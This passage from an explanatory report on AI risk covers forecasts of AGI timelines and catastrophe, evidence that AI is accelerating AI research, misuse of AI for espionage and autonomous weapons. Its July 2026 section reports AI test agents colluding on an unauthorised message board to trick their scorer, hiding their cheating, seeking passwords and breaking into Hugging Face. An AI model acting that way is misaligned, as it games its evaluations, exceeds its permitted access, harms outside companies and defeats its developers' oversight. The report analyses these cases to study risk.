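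Some questions could push people further apart. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. If alignment research went badly, the concerned group might become more worried while the sceptics barely changed their views. Near-term economic effects, though common in public arguments about AI, were weak cruxes for both groups. One highly informative crux was whether each participant's own peers would change their minds. That could be deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

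### The newest dates

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP, a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their AGI forecasts from April and May 2026.

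The definition requires a commercial AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

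The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century, though news reports are likely to quote that date alone. The overall chance of agreement reaches 50% only when the conditional chance, which assumes agreement this century, reaches 62.5%, because 80% × 62.5% = 50%. A straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. This is a rough calculation from medians. The question is also about what panellists will say, so a panel slow to recognise AGI would produce a late date even if the technology came early.

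Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026 its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The earlier date is for a system that passes a handful of tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and an old video game. The later date is for one that can pass a harder conversation test and assemble a model car. Neither system has to beat strong professionals in every office job, so some of the difference from LEAP comes from the definitions.

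The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", forecasts a narrower milestone. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how much effective computing power such a system would need, the project's original model used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier and were somewhat more confident in them, because their model and evidence had improved. An Automated Coder needs to master only one occupation, so it could exist years before AGI as LEAP defines it.

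### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP panellists also considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

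The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* pointed out that respondents had to choose among three scenarios and could not answer "none". Someone who chose "rapid" might expect only that reality would be closer to that scenario than to the other two.

A second, more serious objection was that respondents had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, which is a share of votes and not a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", because people will interpret the same facts differently, should answer 23%. So should an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

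The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, which leaves about 49% for the moderate one. Because these figures are predictions of panellists' choices, we can't use them to determine whether experts consider rapid progress more or less likely than the first version suggested.

The panel is also divided on other questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that about half the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median date such as 2050 doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is.

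The scenarios matter for risk because panellists used them again in May and June 2026, when they forecast a catastrophe with the same 10% death threshold as in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| Progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 28% and 23% are predicted vote shares, so weighting the rows by them would not give an overall risk. If moderate progress carries a risk somewhere in the middle, the overall risk for 2100 should lie between 2% and 10%. That is close to the 2022 range, from 2.13% for superforecasters to 12% for AI experts.

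Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought rapid progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

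### How earlier forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI's eventual result at the Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. On three other AI tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, superforecasters had given the actual results a 7% to 20% chance, and experts 21% to 44%.

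Experts therefore gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did on each of the four questions. This counts in their favour, but the four results probably share one cause, faster progress in AI than almost anyone expected, so they are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but that optimism was wrong. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

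Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and the median beat most individuals.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-range risk, and the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about AI. This removes a common argument for preferring the superforecasters' low figures, that their record is better, but it doesn't support the high figures either. The questions covered about two or three years and included hydrogen prices and carbon capture, which may have little to do with judging the risk of AI catastrophe. A reader of the tournament announcement pointed out that several forecasters with outstanding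 recent records, including Metaculus as a whole, give higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, though he acknowledged that this is a very small sample.

Newer forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours. In 2025, only 23% of the experts had expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared its hardest tier saturated. These misses are a reason to doubt the panel's later AGI dates, though AI can be much better at tests than at doing whole jobs.

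The forecasts for 2030 will be a better test of the two groups. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

### Five years and a century on one scale

A probability for 2030 can't be compared directly with one for 2100. If the risk were the same every year, a probability p over several years would correspond to

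annual risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/years)

Converted to a constant annual probability, the Delphi panel's highest estimate of 21.5% over five years is about 4.7% a year (1 − 0.785^(1/5)). The 2023 AI Impacts survey's median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years is about 0.05% a year (1 − 0.95^(1/100)). The annual figures differ by a factor of about ninety, compared with about four for the original figures.

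| Who estimated | Outcome | Probability | Years | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 21.5% | 5 | 4.7% |
| LEAP experts | One event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% | 24.5 | 3.9% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humans die | 12% | 78 | 0.16% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of humans die | 10% | 74.5 | 0.14% |
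| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 100 | 0.05% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 78 | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humans die | 2.13% | 78 | 0.03% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 78 | 0.005% |

The annual figures are averages, and no forecaster in these studies claimed that the risk is constant. A steady 4.7% a year would make a catastrophe about 97% likely within 75 years, a forecast the Delphi experts never made. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament expected the risk to change, and their medians imply about 0.04% a year until 2030, 0.24% a year from then until 2050, and 0.15% a year for the rest of the century. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while most of the others are medians, and the formula can't correct for that difference.

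Even so, the table shows how much the definition matters, because LEAP experts answered questions about both small and large disasters in the same survey. They gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance by 2050, but gave the death of a tenth of humanity by then only a 1% to 5% chance, depending on how fast AI advances. In annual terms, that makes the smaller disaster 18 to 90 times as likely. Changing the threshold can therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the one between the Delphi panel and the AI authors, even when the same people answer.

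It doesn't explain the whole gap. LEAP experts gave the smaller event a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, which works out to roughly 16% overall. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance by 2030 to a harm with the same financial threshold and a far higher death threshold. The Delphi panellists may have been more worried, or they may have added up many smaller losses, whereas LEAP required a single event.

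When forecasters use the same definition, the remaining differences come from the forecasters themselves. In the 2022 tournament, experts' and superforecasters' probabilities for the rest of the century differed by a factor of six to eight. In the adversarial collaboration, for which the institute had chosen people with opposing views, the two sides gave 20% and 0.12%, a difference of more than 160 times. Eight weeks of argument using a shared definition hardly reduced that gap.

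## What the behaviour of real systems says about the scenarios

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050 or 2100, but most of the scenarios have early stages. If a scenario is under way, some signs should already be visible in how AI companies work and how their systems behave when something goes wrong.

| Scenario | Early sign | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system gains control | AI does more of the research that improves AI, progress speeds up, and one developer's lead widens | Progress keeps its old pace however much AI helps |
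| A small group gains control with obedient AI | One developer privately holds systems far stronger than its rivals' | Rivals stay level, and the best systems reach the public quickly |
| Many systems do harm together | Groups of agents cause harm that none would have caused alone | Agents fail one at a time, and the failures stay small |
| People misuse AI | Attackers leave most of an operation to AI | Attackers use AI only for minor chores |

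A sign is weak evidence for a scenario if we would expect to see it anyway. Suppose someone gives a scenario a 10% chance, and thinks a sign is 90% likely to appear if the scenario is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises their probability only to about 14%. If the sign were only 10% likely when the scenario isn't coming, seeing it would raise their probability to 50%.

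### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models do, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index has six levels, from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in over 90% of the work, but none of the work reached the top level.

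The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company advances. An AI system that writes a program in an hour instead of a day speeds up a project only if the project was waiting for that program. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

A better measure of speed appeared in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports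 that METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, allowing for other uncertainties.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. On that estimate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure.

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. It had raised similar doubts in May, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the sample size and framing of its staff survey. But even if employees were right about their own work, the company could still be moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI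 makes half of the research process 12 times faster and leaves the other half alone:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

The unassisted half soon takes up nearly all the time, so making AI even faster at the rest would add very little.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but says many of the conclusions match his own. METR also warns that the benchmarks cover tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

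Still, the estimates are higher than some informed people expected. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, so the difference does not mean that research sped up in the weeks between the last two estimates.

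### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubling of pace is some way short of an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues defined as years of advances in months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress with no further growth in researchers or computing power. In their model this happens if

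return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make research about 15% more productive.

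Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic engineers in one survey reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

This is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In a simplified version, an initial gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. Outside inputs such as new chips and new staff would then produce two and a half times the progress they would without the loop, but progress would still depend on them. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that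 cannot sustain itself.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. The gains that Anthropic's staff reported in polls doubled in the few months between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the newer model scored less than about five points higher, that doubling would mean an increase of more than 15% per point. The polls shouldn't be taken at face value, but they show how quickly the estimate could become outdated.

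AI also seems to do more than speed up routine coding. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But some of the gains may soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses a chip at 50% of its potential. AI could quickly double the software's efficiency, but after that no further gains of this kind would be possible. Local opposition to data centres could also slow the growth of computing power.

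METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion. The first step of the centralised account looks more plausible than it did a year ago. However, a boost that soon levels off would look much the same at this stage, so the doubling alone doesn't justify near-certainty.

### Has one developer pulled ahead?

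The leading public models are close together. In March 2026, four American companies were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by human votes, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. If the ratings work like the chess ratings that inspired them, the chance that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer is

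1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Anthropic's model led OpenAI's by 22 points, which gives it a 53% chance of winning a vote between their answers. It led the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by 79 points, which gives it a 61% chance. Neither advantage resembles the decisive lead in Bostrom's argument, although votes on ordinary answers may not reveal large differences in difficult research or hacking.

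Openly available models trailed the best closed model by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. The gap is still small, but it widened while copying should have been getting easier, which is mild evidence against Hanson's view that imitation keeps everyone at a similar level.

Leaderboards also leave out unreleased systems. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, and that these account for much of the acceleration METR found. Other companies may have similar models. The public therefore can't tell who leads or by how much, and this secrecy matters most for the scenario in which a small group uses its best systems to seize power.

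A lead of a few months could still be decisive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power if progress accelerates. But the leader would also have to use those months to do something its rivals could not undo after catching up. This is conceivable in computer security, because an attacker can copy its agents and strike many targets at once. It is much harder to imagine in manufacturing or war, where factories, supplies and soldiers would take longer to replace than the lead would last. A short lead therefore looks decisive only if AI research speeds up further research enough to keep widening the lead, or if control of computers alone is enough to hold power, and neither condition has been met so far.

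### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Greenblatt (2026) investigated with two METR researchers and summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One agent decided that it could not solve its task legitimately and opened an unauthorised message board, where more than 50 others posted within hours. Over six days, about 1,200 agents, each running in a separate test environment, used the board to help each other cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents joined it.

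The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared computers and passwords. Most of the agents did not set out to damage the company. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the group.

The incident fits the distributed account in several ways. No person or central program directed the group, although one agent organised a significant part of the cheating. One agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours. An evaluator who tested each agent alone would have missed much of this, because it depended on the agents sharing information and dividing up the work. The incident is a real example of the collusion that Hammond and colleagues described, and it was much larger than any case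 in their report.

The same facts also fit a case of one developer's models failing together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to one research prototype that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that Greenblatt names, accounted for roughly 5%. The agents had similar tasks and the same incentive to cheat, and OpenAI says they ran with reduced safeguards. They resemble the earlier example of 1,000 agents with one shared flaw more than they do an economy of independent firms.

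OpenAI's failures support this reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour first appeared in May, more than two months before the break-in, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop. Better supervision at one company might have prevented the episode.

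The second reading explains more of what happened. So many agents pursued the same goal because they shared a model and an incentive, and the message board helped them get as far as they did. An incident would support the wider distributed account only if it involved agents from several developers, with different owners and goals, and nobody could switch them all off. But the case also shows that the two accounts can overlap, because a single developer can now run enough agents to produce a harmful group by itself. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

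The incident is weaker evidence for the scenario in which one system takes over. The agents sought access and passwords because these would help with their task, which is a modest example of Bostrom's argument that different goals lead to the same intermediate goals. However, their aim was a better test score, and the investigators did not describe any attempt to gain lasting power.

### An attack that people ordered

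In November 2025, Anthropic described a case in which people had deliberately used AI for espionage, unlike the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which nobody at OpenAI wanted. It said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

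We would expect to see this early in a misuse scenario, because AI saved skilled attackers a great deal of labour. The case doesn't show that AI could turn a beginner into a dangerous attacker, since a state-backed group presumably already had experts. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work. The account comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and some security specialists complained that it gave too little technical detail for others to check its claims.

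The harm was also far below any of the surveys' thresholds for catastrophe. For an espionage campaign to become a catastrophe, attackers would need to use their access to do lasting damage to many essential services, faster than defenders could restore them.

### What incidents cannot show

The July figures (700 out of 1,200 agents) don't show that an agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack. The agents influenced each other and mostly ran on the same model, so their choices are closer to one event than to 1,200 separate ones. The figures also come from a week that the investigators studied because an attack had occurred in it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt says the effectiveness of the company's safeguards was outside their remit.

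To estimate how common such behaviour is, researchers would need to know how often agents could have misbehaved but didn't. Anthropic has published part of this information. In August, its monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked over 21,000, or one in 47,000. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the count leaves out anything the monitor missed. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and people examine about 50 of them. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

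Intent is even harder to establish. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI also denies any malicious intent. The agents' written reasoning supports both accounts, but a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its behaviour. Greenblatt found that the agents often tried to hide their cheating yet rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. People who think of AI as a tool will see a badly designed test, while those who worry about misalignment will see systems that pursued a score against their developers' wishes. Both descriptions are accurate, and the owner of the next system to be attacked faces the same practical problem under either one.

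We also cannot tell from these cases how systems with much greater abilities would behave. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for people to lose control of them, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe.

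The agents of July 2026 left a long written record of what they were doing. More capable systems might stop cheating because they understand that nobody wants it, or they might cheat in ways that reviewers miss. A fall in reported incidents would fit either possibility.

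## Autonomous weapons compared with other AI risks

An autonomous weapon attacks because someone wants it to, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which acted against their developer's wishes. Once someone activates the weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade. Most AI researchers in the main survey on the subject opposed work on them, but that doesn't mean the researchers were predicting a catastrophe.

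### Degrees of human control

Engineers and diplomats often describe control by a person's place in the "loop", the sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Chooses or approves each target | A pilot steers a drone into a vehicle by video link |
| In the loop, with guidance | Chooses the target, then lets software steer | A drone keeps following a marked vehicle after losing its radio link |
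| On the loop | Watches the system and can stop it | A ship's gun shoots at incoming missiles automatically |
| Out of the loop | Chooses an area and a type of target, then can't intervene | A drone searches an area for fuel tanks |

Only the last two rows meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Many Russian and Ukrainian drones belong in the second row because an operator picks the target and AI takes over for the "last mile", according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that not every autonomous weapon uses AI. For example, a ship's gun can use fixed rules to recognise a missile by its speed and direction.

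The labels can exaggerate how much a person decides. An officer who has to approve a strike every five seconds, or 720 an hour, is formally in the loop but can't examine any of them properly. Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful" human control. According to Anews, the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

### Why these weapons do not need AGI

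The main technique is computer vision, which lets a program recognise objects in pictures. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes how it works. Developers train the program on thousands of images from broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person". In flight, the drone's computer compares the camera's images with those categories and steers towards a match. Ukrainian intelligence believes that one Russian model, the V2U, also finds its way by comparing the ground below with stored photographs, because jamming often blocks satellite navigation.

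All this can run on a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for civilian robots for several hundred dollars. The program doesn't have to make plans, understand the war or improve itself. Armies have a reason to use it even if it chooses targets less well than a pilot would, because a piloted drone is of little use once jamming cuts its radio link.

Obeying the laws of war takes much more than recognising an object. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender depends on context that a category such as "person" leaves out. Autonomous weapons are dangerous partly because they need so little capability that an army can build one long before anyone can build one that makes these judgements well.

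### What happened in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined wreckage. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the target.

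According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings are confirmed.

Investigators had noticed that Russian drones of this kind had no antennas for remote control. The missing antennas prove little on their own, because a drone could also follow a pre-programmed route without them. An unencrypted computer module provided better evidence. It contained pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of object the system had learned to attack. The Insider says that the experts found these computers in other Russian drones, while International Business Times reports that debris from the July strike contained one too. If only the other drones had them, the conclusion about this strike depends partly on how similar the drones were.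 Most of the people who examined the evidence were also on one side of the war.

People chose the petrol station, so the claim that AI guided the drone "entirely" is overstated. The drone would still count as an autonomous weapon if, as investigators believe, nobody picked or approved the final target.

The evidence from an earlier case in Libya is weaker. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a data link, against retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had killed someone after choosing its own target.

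Outsiders will often be unable to settle such cases, because a strike looks the same on video whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and governments may want to exaggerate their technology or hide how little control they have over it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have used armed drones of this kind in a few instances but not widely. Autonomous weapons are therefore already a danger, but most of the harm people fear from them is still a prediction.

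### How the harm could grow

Each piloted drone needs its own pilot, so an army with 500 pilots can attack about 500 targets at a time. If each pilot could instead launch 100 drones that find their own targets, the army could attack 50,000. At an assumed $1,000 each, the drones would cost $50 million, less than one modern fighter aircraft. Guns, nets and interceptors would stop some of them, but jamming the link to the pilot would no longer work.

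Cheap parts also make the weapons hard to contain. Nvidia told the New York Times that it doesn't sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but can't track what resellers do with it. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western countries had restricted such exports. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them. Once someone has trained the software, copying it costs almost nothing. But a small group would still need explosives and a way to launch an attack unnoticed, and a piloted drone might work just as well. The bigger change would come if states mass-produced autonomous drones and then lost, sold or gave away some of them.

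Autonomous weapons can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Suppose a drone that has learned to recognise fuel tanks hits a bus with a similar tank on its roof. The commander chose the area but not the bus, the programmers chose the training pictures but not the area, and the company that made the computer intended it for robots. Each can blame the others, and prosecutors usually have to show what a person intended or knew. Responsibility is sometimes clearer than this. In Zaporizhzhia, people decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and they are responsible for that decision even if software chose the tank.

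The gravest danger may come from opposing systems that react to each other faster than people can. Suppose each side's system answers an attack with 1.5 times as much force and needs two seconds to do so. After 20 responses, or 40 seconds, the force has grown by a factor of

1.5^20 ≈ 3,300

Real systems would run out of ammunition much sooner, but an officer who needs a minute to understand what is happening would still be too late. The damage depends on what the systems control. Two groups of border drones might only destroy each other, but an exchange that seemed to threaten a country's nuclear forces could start a far larger war.

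### Would machines make war worse?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that small autonomous drones would be weapons of mass destruction because a few people could launch a million of them without pilots. They could also be more tempting to use than nuclear weapons, since an attacker could kill all the men of fighting age in a city, or the members of one ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which unknown attackers use such drones to murder politicians and students.

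Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks autonomous weapons might eventually reduce civilian deaths. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to save itself, and it feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US military survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He has designed software to block attacks that would break the laws of war. He has supported a moratorium on the use of autonomous weapons until they can follow those laws better than people do.

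Arkin and Russell could both be right, because Arkin is concerned with the share of attacks that go wrong and Russell with how many attacks there could be. Suppose human soldiers kill civilians in 5% of attacks and machines in only 2%. In 1,000 attacks, soldiers would kill civilians in 50 and machines in 20. But if machines make attacking so cheap that the army launches 5,000 attacks, they would kill civilians in 100.

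Arkin's argument also depends on armies waiting until the better machines are ready. If the findings from Zaporizhzhia are correct, Russia tried out a drone in a city before the drone could reliably fly around a building. This is a reason to doubt that armies will wait during a war, although one strike by one army can't refute an argument about what future machines might do.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, worries most about control. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he compares the danger of a "flash war" with the stock market's flash crash. An exchange can suspend trading when prices move abnormally, but no one has the power to halt a war between countries in the same way. He also points out that, unlike one soldier's misjudgement, a software error can be repeated across a whole fleet before anyone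 steps in. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which shoot down missiles largely automatically, hit two friendly aircraft in Iraq and killed three crew members.

Scharre criticised *Slaughterbots*, arguing that defences against small drones exist and that the film assumed governments would mass-produce such weapons and then fail to keep them from terrorists. Russell and his co-authors answered that the defences were inadequate and that manufacturers were already working on similar products. The war in Ukraine has since shown that states will mass-produce cheap attack drones, which supports Russell's point about production. The war has also led both armies to develop many new defences, and no one has yet used autonomous drones to kill on the scale Russell describes.

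### What AI researchers say

In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Russell. They expected the weapons to become feasible within years, not decades, and feared an arms race that would make them as common as Kalashnikov rifles. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN about the same danger. In 2018, the institute organised a pledge not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

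The 2015 letter was right about timing if the Zaporizhzhia findings hold up. But open letters can't show what share of researchers agree, because people who disagree don't sign. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence of that. In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Some had papers at the 2018 conferences, while others had papers from 2015 and had taken part in the first AI Impacts survey. Of those contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents had less influential publication records than those who didn't reply and were more likely to work at universities.

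Each respondent considered two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random. For each one, they rated how strongly they would support or oppose researchers working on it in the country where they themselves worked, from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

| Military use | Average answer | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
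| Logistics | +0.5 | 6% |

Respondents who opposed a use then said what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on it. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves, 42% would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Of all respondents, 31% would resign or threaten to, and 25% would speak out in public. The two resignation figures imply that about three-quarters of all respondents were at least somewhat opposed (31% ÷ 42% ≈ 74%).

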